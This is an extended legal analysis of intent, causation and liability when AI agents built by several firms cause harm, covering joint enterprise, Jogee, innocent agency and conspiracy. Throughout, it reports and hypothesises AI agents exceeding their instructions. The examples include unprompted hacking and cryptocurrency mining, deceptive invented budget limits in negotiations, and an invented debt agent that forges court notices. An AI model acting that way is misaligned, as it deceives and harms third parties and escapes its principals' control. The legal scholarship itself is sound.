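# Attributing intent when harm comes from several parties who never coordinated

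## How harm can arise with no shared plan

When several people or companies contribute to the same harm, a court has to decide which of them are legally responsible. A shared plan makes this easier because it is evidence of what each party intended. Sometimes there is no plan, and each party does something ordinary for its own reasons, but their actions combine to cause an injury that none of them had in mind. Courts in the United States, England and the European Union have several doctrines for such cases, many of which long predate computers. Lawyers are now trying to apply them to AI agents, which are often built by several firms and use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software.

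Much depends on whether each party intended the harm or only foresaw it. *Intent* means acting in order to bring about a result, though some rules also count a result that the actor knew was virtually certain. *Foresight* is weaker. It means realising that a result may follow, without aiming at it.

In an invented case, a *developer* trains a general-purpose model and releases it. A *fine-tuner* trains it further to collect debts persistently. A *tool provider* supplies a connector that lets the resulting agent send messages and take payments. The *user*, a firm, tells the agent to collect its overdue invoices by Friday. The agent copies a law firm's template and sends 4,000 forged court notices. Three hundred people each pay $200 they do not owe, for a total of $60,000. Nobody in this *AI chain* asked for forgery, and the four parties never discussed court notices.

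Real systems have done comparable things. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites an agent that hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency while Alibaba was training it, although no task prompt had requested this. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without direct human instruction, as the law firm Penningtons recounts in *AI liability enters the real world*. Such conduct is possible when a person sets the goal and the agent selects the means, which Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call solution autonomy in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. In the debt case, the user chose the goal and the deadline, and the agent chose forgery as a means.

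*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports a milder version from an experiment. In 100 negotiations between AI agents that had objectives but no contract templates or playbooks, the agents regularly made up budget ceilings and cost constraints to win concessions, though no prompt had told them to. Bluffing about a budget is much less serious than forging a court notice, and human negotiators bluff too, so the experiment supports only the modest point that AI agents can use deception as a means to an end without being asked to.

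### Who meant it, who caused it, who pays

People often confuse these three questions. They reason that because nobody meant the harm, nobody should be held liable, or that because the developer built the thing, the developer must be to blame.

Whether anyone intended the forgery depends on the parties' states of mind, and it seems no one did. All four parties are still candidates for having caused it, since causation depends on events. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the two questions separate tests. A person is causally responsible if the outcome would not have happened without that person's act or omission. Volitional responsibility depends on whether the person could have done otherwise, and ignorance or compulsion can excuse them unless the ignorance was deliberate or careless.

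One party may have to pay for harm that another party helped cause. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. One of its examples, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is a National Health Service trust that uses a defective AI diagnostic tool. In England the trust cannot escape liability to the patient by pointing to the developer's fault, but it can pay and then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

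In the debt case the $60,000 loss lies, for now, with the 300 people who paid. It stays there unless some rule moves it, and a rule can move it without anyone having meant the forgery. (Whether each liable party then owes the whole sum or only its own share is a further matter.)

### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers grade states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The best-known American scale, which has four grades of fault, is in the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, wrote the Code as a template for states to adopt. It has no legal force of its own, but New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows it almost word for word. Pennsylvania has the same four grades, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no fault.

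| Rung | Test in the *Model Penal Code* | What would meet it in the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's "conscious object" | Someone tells the agent to forge court notices |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | The user reads the first hundred notices, sees that they are fake, and lets the agent send the rest |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | The fine-tuner sees fake legal threats in its own tests and ships the model unchanged |
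| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | The fine-tuner trains for persistence and never checks what the model does when a debtor refuses |
| Strict liability | No state of mind | A statute penalises whoever issues a false court notice, whatever they knew |

Under the Code, a prosecutor must prove the required state of mind for each material element of the offence. The user in the debt case intended to collect money, but that does not establish a purpose to deceive. Proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Where a statute specifies no state of mind, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. The Code limits strict liability to minor offences called violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

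American civil law draws some of these distinctions differently. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a person who knows that a consequence is substantially certain is treated as having desired it, so intent covers both purpose and knowledge. Civil negligence is also easier to prove than criminal negligence, since ordinary carelessness is enough.

On these facts alone, none of the four parties acted with purpose or knowledge regarding the forgery. The fine-tuner comes closest. It chose the trait that turned a reminder service into a source of pressure, and it knew the targets would be debtors, so it is at least plausibly negligent, and its test results could raise that to recklessness. The developer's culpability depends on what it had learned about its model fabricating documents and whether it passed that on. The user may have been careless in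 giving an agent a deadline and letting it write to thousands of people unsupervised. The tool provider had no reason to read the messages it carried, so it probably wasn't even negligent. That changes if the law firm complains and the account is still open two days later.

Krook is more pessimistic about liability. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook finds that neither the user nor the developer has criminal intent, so neither is liable. Gervais and Nay answer that American criminal law does not always require intent to cause the precise harm. They would look at the decision to deploy. A company that releases an agent into a high-risk field, knowing that such agents pursue goals in ways it cannot fully control, may be reckless even if it never imagined the particular crime. They add that a company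 that declines to run available stress tests may be wilfully blind, which American courts treat as knowledge.

Both steps are harder than they look. Recklessness under the Code means disregarding a substantial risk *of the element in question*, and being aware that agents misbehave in general falls short of being aware that this one may well forge documents. The Code's nearest equivalent to wilful blindness requires awareness of a "high probability" that the fact exists, which a fine-tuner that never thought to test does not have. Fraud and forgery offences in the United States also commonly require purpose or knowledge, and for those offences proving recklessness would not be enough to convict. Krook's "not liable" is therefore too hasty as a general answer, but it may well be right for the most natural charges in the debt case.

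### Three ways in which contributions combine

Sometimes every contribution was necessary, which is the simplest reading of the debt case. The agent could not have existed without the model, sent anything without the connector, or had a task without the user's instruction. Without the extra training, it might have sent two polite reminders and stopped. English and American courts start from the "but for" test, under which a defendant's conduct counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All four parties satisfy this test.

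The test admits so many causes that it cannot pick out the one that matters. Thompson points out that choosing among causes brings in other considerations, such as whether someone failed in a duty. It is also hard to prove what an agent would have done under different conditions. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce expects experts to help by experiment, reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios. For the fine-tuner, that would mean giving the same instruction to the model with and without the debt-collection training. If forgeries appear in 60 runs out of 100 with the training and in 5 without it, the court has evidence that the training made forgery more likely, but it still does not know whether this particular forgery would have happened without the training.

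In a second pattern, one of several parties caused the harm and nobody can tell which. Suppose that two unconnected firms ran similar agents in the same week, each agent sent 2,000 identical notices, and the records are gone. A woman who paid $200 can prove that one of the two firms' agents wrote to her. Because each firm is equally likely to have sent the notice, she cannot show that either was more likely than not the sender. On the ordinary civil standard she loses against both, although one of them has her money. English law has an exception for a version of this problem. In *Fairchild*, several exposures could have given the claimant mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, and science could not identify the one responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce sees no reason why this approach could not extend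 to AI, but its statement does not bind any court, and English judges have so far kept the exception narrow.

In the remaining pattern, no single contribution seems to matter, either because it was replaceable or because it was too small. The tool provider can argue that if it had refused, the user would quickly have bought a connector elsewhere. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. If it excuses one supplier, it excuses all the others too, and then no one is responsible. Thompson therefore adopts a modified test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The tool provider's excuse fails under this test because the user would have needed its connector if there had been no rival ones.

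Causation is harder to establish when each contribution is small. A man might receive ten false notices from ten unconnected agents and pay because of their combined weight, when eight would have been enough. He would still have paid if any one of them had been missing, so none is a but-for cause. Hart and Honoré's test does not help either, since no other notice was sufficient by itself. English law has a separate doctrine of material contribution to damage, for wrongdoers who each contribute to a harm that would have occurred anyway, and the taskforce thinks that it too could apply to AI. Even so, the Law Gazette reported that the statement warned of possible "liability gaps" over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

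### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers described this problem before AI agents existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. The usual responses were to blame whoever sat at the top or to blame everyone collectively, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and instead considered each official's causal contribution and excuses.

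In the 2017 restatement, Thompson concedes that this has a limit. After a large organisational disaster, an investigator can assign every individual the blame they deserve and still find that the damage exceeds the total of that blame. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's structure and holding them accountable if they leave a known defect in place.

That remedy assumes an organisation, but an AI chain has no head who could make the appointment and no shared files. American courts have sometimes pooled what different employees of one company knew, whereas the four parties in the debt case are strangers. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge divides along such a chain. Developers know how their model can fail but not how others will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the model can fail. The firms in between customise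 the model for the settings in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. In the debt case, the developer might know that its model sometimes fabricates documents under pressure, while only the user knows that there is a Friday deadline.

The *responsibility gap* is a different problem, which can arise even when only one party is involved. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that learns changes its own rules in use, so no manual can specify its behaviour. Matthias imagines an adaptive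 lift that strands an executive for half an hour and makes him miss an expensive meeting, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Later writers disagree about how serious this gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Much depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be held responsible for it. Thompson holds executives responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes *of that kind* were probable. By that standard, the fine-tuner is not excused by its inability to predict the law firm's template, because it could have predicted that a system trained not to give up would sometimes use improper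 means to pressure people. The gap in the debt case is therefore real but narrower than Matthias's argument implies, since it affects the question of who intended the forgery far more than the question of who should be held responsible for it.

### Why the agent's own intent does not count

The gap would close if courts could treat the agent as the party that meant the harm, but current law rules this out, partly by definition. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or unincorporated association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. In England, according to the taskforce, AI has no legal personality and cannot be liable in its own right. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives a further reason, that present AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do.

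Gervais and Nay do not think the lack of a mind can be decisive, since corporations have no minds and American courts convict them. They object instead that punishment requires something people can meaningfully blame and sanction. They would let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, with the consequences falling on the people or companies behind it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and propose giving some agents a limited set of legal obligations. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a claimant can have a ship arrested and sold when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds. The idea is most useful when an agent has outlived its owner or nobody can trace one. In the debt case, all four parties are identifiable, and a judgment against the agent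 might let them avoid responsibility.

### Looking for intent, or doing without it

The remaining parties, the humans and companies, can be held responsible in two ways. The first way is to look for intent, or at least knowledge, in each party separately, inferring it from what the party did and had been told. Conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful, so it does not cover parties who never coordinated. The second way is to impose liability without intent, either by measuring conduct against a standard of reasonable care or by attaching liability to a role, such as manufacturer of a defective product.

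Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards for AI. They would presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and they would hold the people who design and use the programs to reasonable care even where a human actor would be liable only for recklessness or worse. American law sometimes requires a subjective test to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood that his words were threatening, because it feared that a looser rule would deter lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking.

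But the program's makers and users would pay the damages or serve the sentence, and a loose rule can frighten them out of useful work just as it can frighten a speaker. The argument is stronger for compensation than for punishment. Looking for intent in the debt case would probably leave no one convicted of forgery and 300 people still out of pocket. A rule of reasonable care might get them their money back, but in deciding compensation it would treat a fine-tuner that saw fake threats in testing and shipped anyway much like one that had merely failed to test.

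## Joint enterprise and crimes committed through people who do not know

Criminal courts have dealt for centuries with crimes that one person commits and others help with. English lawyers call the person who commits the act the *principal* and anyone who helps or encourages them an *accessory*. Section 8 of the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 lets a court try and punish an accessory as a principal, so the lookout at a bank robbery is guilty of robbery. This is *secondary liability*, or liability for someone else's wrong. In cases of group violence it is usually called *joint enterprise*, a term with no strict legal meaning.

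Joint enterprise looks promising for an AI chain because it does not depend on a plan. For about thirty years, English courts also applied a version in which foresight was enough for guilt, and under it they convicted people who never intended the harm.

### The foresight rule

In *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1985), the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, ruled on when someone who joins another person in one crime (crime A) is also guilty of a further crime his partner commits (crime B). It held that he is guilty of crime B if he foresaw that his partner might commit it and carried on with crime A anyway, even if he neither wanted crime B nor meant to help with it. Suppose two men burgle a house, the owner wakes, and one of the burglars stabs him to death. Under this rule, the other burglar is guilty of murder if he foresaw that his partner might use a knife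 with intent to do serious harm. The House of Lords confirmed the rule for England in *Powell and English* in the 1990s.

Murder was now easier to prove against an accessory than against the killer, who was guilty only if he intended to kill or seriously injure. The judges in *Powell and English* recognised this anomaly but accepted it for practical reasons. Lord Steyn thought that joint crimes escalate too easily, and that the law on accessories would be much less useful if prosecutors had to prove each accessory's specific intention. Lord Hutton added that an accessory to a bank robbery has time to think beforehand, whereas the robber who meets a guard may have to decide on the spot whether to shoot.

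### What *Jogee* changed

The UK Supreme Court and the Privy Council abandoned the rule in a joint judgment, *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016). Jogee and a friend, Hirsi, had spent an evening drinking and taking drugs before going to a woman's house in Leicester. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed the woman's partner to death in the hallway. Jogee was mostly outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to do really serious harm, and the jury convicted him.

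That direction followed the rule in *Chan Wing-Siu*, so the conviction could not stand once the court rejected it. According to the judgment, "the error was to equate foresight with intent to assist". A jury may infer intent from foresight, which is sometimes strong evidence of it, but does not have to.

Lords Hughes and Toulson also answered the practical arguments. They saw no objective evidence that the earlier law had failed to protect the public. The robber with the gun had an earlier choice too, when deciding whether to bring it, and many accessories have no time to think, such as young people drawn into a bar fight. Murder in England already has a fairly low threshold, since an intention to cause serious injury is enough, and the foresight rule lowered it further for the accessory, who did less.

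Under the restated law, the prosecution must prove that the accessory assisted or encouraged the crime, and that he intended to assist or encourage the principal to commit it with whatever state of mind the crime requires. He must also know any existing facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. In the judgment's example, one person encourages another to take a stranger's bicycle without permission and return it, but the other keeps it. The taker is guilty of theft, while the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking, because he did not encourage the taker to keep it.

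A person can intend to help with a crime without wanting it to happen. Someone who supplies a weapon so that the buyer can commit a crime may not care whether the buyer uses it, but he can still be guilty if the buyer does. The helper also doesn't need to know exactly what crime will be committed. In *Maxwell*, a Northern Ireland case that the judgment relies on, a man guided a car to a country inn knowing that the men in the car planned a violent attack, but not whether they would shoot or use a bomb. The courts held that he knew enough to be guilty.

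A person who sees a crime in progress and deliberately helps is an accessory, even if he and the principal have never agreed on anything or exchanged a word. Agreeing to commit a crime is a separate offence, conspiracy. Being present or being a friend of the principal is not enough by itself, although a jury may decide that someone's presence was meant as support.

The most flexible part of the restated law is *conditional intent*. Bank robbers who carry guns presumably hope not to fire them, but a jury may conclude that they all intended to shoot if they met resistance. If the group agreed on crime A, and the accessory must have foreseen that the principal might well commit crime B, the jury may infer that the accessory intended crime B if the occasion arose. The jury may also decline to draw that inference, which it could not do under the old rule. Still, an accessory who would have been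 convicted before 2016 will often be convicted on the same facts now.

A person who foresaw a killing but did not intend to assist it seldom escapes conviction. If he joins a violent attack without intending that anyone suffer serious harm, and the victim dies, he is guilty of manslaughter. The same is true if he helps with any other unlawful act that all sober and reasonable people would realise carried a risk of some harm, and someone dies as a result. The exception is when the principal commits an "overwhelming supervening act" that nobody in the accessory's position could have contemplated and that reduces the accessory's contribution to mere background. The judges called hopeless the argument by Jogee's lawyers that he was guilty of neither murder nor manslaughter. A jury convicted him of manslaughter at a retrial later in 2016.

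The ruling did little for people already in prison. To appeal an old conviction, a prisoner needs exceptional permission from the Court of Appeal and must show "substantial injustice". The change in the law is not enough to show that. *Autism and the criminal law* (Gerry, 2026) describes one such prisoner, Alex Henry, who threw a punch and his phone in a confrontation and then fled. He learned only later that a friend had used a knife. He was convicted of murder in 2014, with a minimum term of 19 years, and the Court of Appeal has since refused him permission to appeal. Gerry was Jogee's barrister and drafted Henry's petition for mercy, so this is an advocate's account. She also reports that the Law Commission has doubted the legal basis of the substantial-injustice test.

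### Australia kept the foresight rule

In *Miller v The Queen* (2016), decided six months after *Jogee*, Australia's highest court refused to give up the foresight rule that *Jogee* had rejected. Australian lawyers call this rule *extended joint criminal enterprise*. Four people had been involved in a fight in South Australia in which one of them, Betts, stabbed a man to death. The other three appealed against their murder convictions. The High Court still allowed their appeals, because the court below had not properly reviewed whether the evidence, including evidence that the three were drunk, could support the verdicts.

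*Accessory Liability* (Krebs, 2017) quotes the Australian test, under which a person is guilty of murder if he is party to an agreement to commit a crime, foresees that a partner acting with murderous intention might cause death or really serious injury, and continues to take part. The common law version of this doctrine applies only in New South Wales and South Australia, according to a paper published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2018).

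Australian judges had defended the rule on a different basis in an earlier case. An ordinary accessory is guilty because he contributed to someone else's crime. The judges said that a party to an extended enterprise is guilty because he embarked on crime A with the others, so there is no anomaly in requiring a different state of mind. Lords Hughes and Toulson had considered this theory and saw no need for a second kind of secondary liability. The theory explains why the two tests can differ, but not why a person who agreed to a burglary should be labelled a murderer when a manslaughter conviction is available for those who took part in something dangerous.

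Krebs finds that the majority in *Miller* mostly repeated familiar arguments for the rule and that the decision rests on policy. Justice Gageler dissented. In a passage reproduced in the University of Melbourne case note *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)*, he called the problem one of "over-criminalisation" and said that removing the doctrine would strengthen the common law. The Victorian paper reports that most commentators think the English court was right. Their view is stronger on the merits, because the policy case for the rule depends on a gap in public protection that nobody has shown to exist.

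### Where reform stands in England

Critics of English law have since turned from the accessory's state of mind to what he must do to be liable. The prosecution need not prove that his help or encouragement had any effect on the principal, and very little of either is required. Krook cites *Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal considered a man who hears that someone is going to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would be enough encouragement.

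In February 2026 Lord Garnier, a Conservative peer, proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made accessories liable only for "making a significant contribution" to the crime. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), he argued that two Court of Appeal decisions, *Rowe* (2021) and *Hussain* (2023), had removed the prosecution's need to prove any measurable contribution, leaving juries no way to tell a bystander from a helper. The test came from the legal scholar Matthew Dyson, who also suggested that a person should be liable for *procuring* a crime only if they brought it about.

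The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that juries would disagree about whether a lookout, for example, had made a significant contribution, and that similar defendants would get different verdicts. Lord Garnier answered that juries already make such judgements when they decide whether someone acted in self-defence. He has a point, and the existing law leaves juries just as free to disagree about what counts as encouragement. He had proposed the amendment to draw a response from the government, and he withdrew it at the end of the debate. A significant-contribution test would matter to a tool provider in an AI chain, because the user could have replaced its connector within minutes.

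Two months later the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a London charity, published figures on how prosecutors use the law. *Joint Enterprise* (Tuv, Mills and Waller, 2026) found that homicide cases in England and Wales with three or more defendants rose from 18 in 1984 to 54 in 2024, or from about 3 per cent of the total to nearly 10 per cent. Around three in ten Black people convicted of homicide were convicted in cases with at least four defendants, compared with about one in ten White people. Just over half of the children under 16 convicted of murder between 2010 and 2024 were "secondary suspects". The share of secondary suspects convicted of manslaughter who received more than ten years, not counting life sentences, rose from 7 per cent in 2012 to 42 per cent in 2022.

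The study found no lasting effect from *Jogee*. The number of secondary suspects prosecuted for murder and manslaughter stayed roughly level. More of them were convicted of murder than of manslaughter in every year except 2016/17, the first after the ruling, and then the old ratio returned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Home Office marks one suspect in each case as the principal and everyone else as secondary. Two men who both stabbed the victim would appear as one principal and one secondary suspect, although both could be convicted as principals. The figures therefore cannot separate out the defendants whose cases depended on foresight. They are still consistent with the judgment, which left juries free to infer intent from much the same facts as before.

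One case in the study shows how loose the conduct requirement can be. Ian, aged twenty, ran towards a street fight because, he said, he wanted to break it up. Prosecutors charged him with murder and told the jury that he had assisted by distracting the victim's friends. When CCTV showed that the fatal blow came before he arrived, they argued instead that he had encouraged the attack. The jury acquitted him, but he had already spent six months in prison awaiting trial. Tuv and colleagues would require a material contribution to the offence. They would also introduce a separate sentencing framework for accessories and a review before charge in which prosecutors set out what each defendant did and intended.

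Better data are beginning to appear. The Howard League (2026), a prison reform charity, reports that the Crown Prosecution Service brought 188 joint enterprise cases of homicide or attempted homicide in 2025–26, against 538 defendants, almost one in five of whom were children. These numbers do not separate accessories from principals either.

Reform of the doctrine is some way off. In June 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on homicide. *Law of homicide* (2026) makes no proposals on complicity, because complicity applies to every crime and not only to killings. The paper does propose splitting murder into two degrees, depending on whether the killer intended death or only serious injury. In some cases this would let courts distinguish accessories from killers more accurately. The Commission's final report is due in 2028.

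### Innocent agents

Unlike the helpers discussed above, who know roughly what is going on, some people perform a criminal act without knowing it. English law treats such a person as an *innocent agent* and the one who used him as the principal, as if the principal had performed the act himself. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule for American states that follow it.

One of Krook's two English examples is *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their small daughter, who died. The wife did not know the apple was poisoned, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. Archer, who had advised Saunders and supplied the poison, was not an accessory to the girl's death, because he had helped with a plan to kill the wife and Saunders had let a different killing happen. The court thus limited a helper's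 guilt to the crime he had helped with, four centuries before *Jogee*.

In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife. Leak knew that she did not consent, while Cogan believed that she did. A jury convicted Cogan of rape, so Krook is wrong to write that he was never charged. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because an honest belief in consent was then a defence, even if unreasonable. The court upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting the rape, and said that prosecutors could also have charged him as the principal, acting through Cogan.

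The rule holds the person who knew guilty, rather than the person who acted. It cannot make anyone guilty if nobody knew, which limits its use for AI agents.

### When an AI agent does the hiring

Krook is mainly concerned that AI agents can now pay people to do physical work. A platform called RentAHuman lets agents advertise jobs, and one agent used it to request a cold Pepsi for its user at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook asks what happens if an agent uses such jobs to divide up a terrorist attack. One worker buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space, and others find a big sporting event and buy the tickets. Each task is lawful, and a worker who knows only about his own task is an innocent agent.

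Who is guilty then depends on the user, whose intent varies across Krook's scenarios. In the first, the user never asked for the pyramid scheme, and the agent hires freelancers to register the company and arrange its meetings. The freelancers are innocent if they know nothing, and since the user knows nothing either, nobody can be held responsible as principal. But if a hired bookkeeper notices that all the returns come from new recruits and carries on, he can be guilty even though the user who set everything in motion is not. The law would then convict only the lowest-paid person in the scheme. Krook sees a similar danger when the user is anonymous, because the workers may be the only people the police can find.

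In the second scenario the user does intend a crime, such as a bank robbery, and Krook rightly finds the user guilty. Krook classes the user as an accessory or conspirator, but an accessory needs a principal, and an AI agent cannot be one. It is simpler to treat the user as the principal, the software as a tool, and any unwitting workers as innocent agents.

The user's liability is difficult to determine when the agent goes further than the user asked. Krook argues that the user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possible outcome, citing *Chan Wing-Siu*. English courts have not applied that test since 2016, so this conclusion needs reworking.

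Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a rival firm's customer database. The agent hires a freelancer, who knowingly joins the break-in and then threatens to publish the data unless the rival pays. The break-in is crime A and the blackmail is crime B. The table treats the user and the freelancer as partners in the break-in.

| What the user thought or said about blackmail | Under *Chan Wing-Siu* | In England since *Jogee* |
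|---|---|---|
| It never occurred to the user | Not guilty of blackmail | Not guilty of blackmail |
| The user thought it possible, hoped it would not happen, and carried on | Guilty | Guilty only if the jury infers that the user intended to assist or encourage it |
| The user said to demand money if the data proved hard to sell | Guilty | Guilty, because the intent was conditional and the condition came about |

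The law changed for the case in the middle row, which is likely to be the most common, since anyone who reads the news knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. To convict the user of blackmail, a jury would need more than that general awareness, perhaps a message telling the agent to do whatever it takes. In homicide cases a jury can return a lesser verdict of manslaughter, but blackmail has no equivalent, although the user remains guilty of the break-in.

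If the agent sends the threat itself, without a freelancer, secondary liability does not apply because no person has committed the blackmail as principal. The prosecution would have to prove that the user committed it through the software, with the intent that blackmail requires. Foresight can still be enough for offences such as criminal damage, where English law accepts recklessness.

Krook also says that workers who helped are immune if the user calls the robbery off. That was broadly true of English law before the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crme with the intention of assisting it, whether or not the crime takes place. A firearms instructor who knew about the planned robbery and meant to help is guilty even if the robbery never happens. Under the same Act, a person does not intend to assist merely because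 assistance was a foreseeable result of his actions. The court drew the same line nine years later in *Jogee*.

In the last scenario, a user instructs a team of agents, which instruct other agents, which hire people, and each branch knows only its own part. Krook thinks the user's intent would be hard to uncover and the developer very unlikely to be liable. Extra layers make proof harder, but they don't change the rule for a user who intended the crime. If he told the agents to empty pensioners' bank accounts, it doesn't matter which agent did it or what trick it used. A user with a lawful goal has no criminal intent, however many layers there are.

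Across five scenarios with four parties in each, Krook counts one outcome in which the party is clearly liable, ten that depend on further facts, and nine in which the party is not liable, and concludes that the criminal law needs reform. This count exaggerates the gap in the law, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and a developer going free while a guilty user is convicted is not alone a failure of the law. The misaligned agent scenario is better evidence of a gap, because a crime-like harm occurs and there may be no guilty person.

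### The debt case, run twice

Suppose English law governs the debt-collection agent, and nobody learns of the 4,000 forged notices until the agent has sent them all. None of the four parties is then liable under joint enterprise, because the agent is not a person and so there is no principal whose crime they could have assisted. Even the old foresight rule would not have helped a prosecutor, nor would the Australian one, because both require an agreed crime A and collecting overdue invoices is lawful. Neither rule would apply to the fine-tuner even if the fine-tuner had clearly foreseen fake legal threats.

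The knowledge requirement also protects the suppliers. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an English builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum, taking the extra money in advance, and a firm of solicitors handled the sale. The Divisional Court held that two partners who had not known about the £250 were not guilty of aiding and abetting him. The tool provider is in the same position as those two if it delivers messages without knowing that they are forged. Innocent agency does not establish liability either, because everyone in the chain is innocent.

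Now suppose the user reads the log at the end of the first day, sees that the 100 notices the agent has sent are fake, and lets it carry on. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud in England by dishonestly making a statement that he knows is or might be untrue, intending to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. From that evening the user knows the notices are fake and wants money from the people who believe them. The user can be guilty as the principal for the other 3,900 notices, with the agent as the instrument and the tool provider as an unwitting carrier. The first 100 remain outside the offence, because learning later that a statement was false does not make it fraudulent to have sent it.

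The defence would say that the user did nothing after reading the log, and English criminal law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act. Krook discusses this objection for developers. Courts have treated a failure to intervene as participation where the defendant had the power to control the person committing the crime, as in a 1907 case about a man in the passenger seat of a car. Krook thinks a developer is not in that position when someone else prompts the model. A user who has the log open and can stop the agent is much closer to it. The comparison is imperfect because the car had a human driver who could be the principal. A prosecutor would probably argue instead that running the agent is the user's own continuing act, which became fraudulent once the user knew. That argument is easier to make if the user uploads more debtors' names the next morning.

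The user's knowledge does not make the other three guilty, because each becomes an accessory only through what they know and do themselves. If the user forwards the log to the fine-tuner and asks for help keeping the agent running, and the fine-tuner provides it, the fine-tuner can be guilty without having agreed to anything. The tool provider's position is less clear. If the law firm complains that someone is forging its notices and a manager deliberately keeps the account open, a jury could find that the company intended to assist, even if it cared only about the subscription fee. But English law generally judges a company's intent by what its senior people knew and intended, so a complaint that nobody beyond the support desk has read would probably not be enough.

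## Conspiracy and the need for an agreement

In conspiracy, the agreement is itself the crime, so the parties can be guilty even if none of them carries out the plan. A person can become an accessory, by contrast, without agreeing to anything.

To convict someone under the general federal conspiracy statute in the United States, a prosecutor must prove that two or more people agreed to commit a federal offence or to defraud the government, that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement and intended it to succeed, and that at least one party committed an *overt act* to carry it out. The act can be lawful in itself, such as renting a van. English law does not require an overt act. Under the Criminal Law Act 1977, the parties must agree on a course of conduct that will necessarily involve an offence if carried out as they intend, and they must intend or know the facts that make it criminal.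 Recklessness about those facts is not enough, even where it would be enough for the offence itself. Victims in both countries can also sue conspirators for damages, but they too must prove that the defendants combined.

A conspiracy requires an agreement between persons, so a user cannot conspire with an AI agent. Some American states follow the *Model Penal Code* and convict a defendant who sincerely agrees with someone who is only pretending to agree, such as an undercover police officer. But even the Code requires an agreement with another "person", which an AI agent is not. The user in Krook's bank robbery is therefore not a conspirator unless another person has agreed to the plan.

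Conspirators seldom write their agreement down, so juries usually infer it from conduct. Suppose three builders bid for six school contracts. Each wins two, and the losing bids are always exactly 10 per cent higher and contain the same misspelling. The bids are hard to explain without an agreement, even though nobody overheard the builders make one.

### Liability for the other conspirators' crimes

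Once there is an agreement, American federal law can make each party guilty of crimes that the others commit. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who dealt in untaxed whiskey. A jury found Daniel guilty of conspiracy and of six tax offences. Walter had committed the tax offences alone, some of them while Daniel was in prison for other crimes, and there was no evidence that Daniel knew about them.

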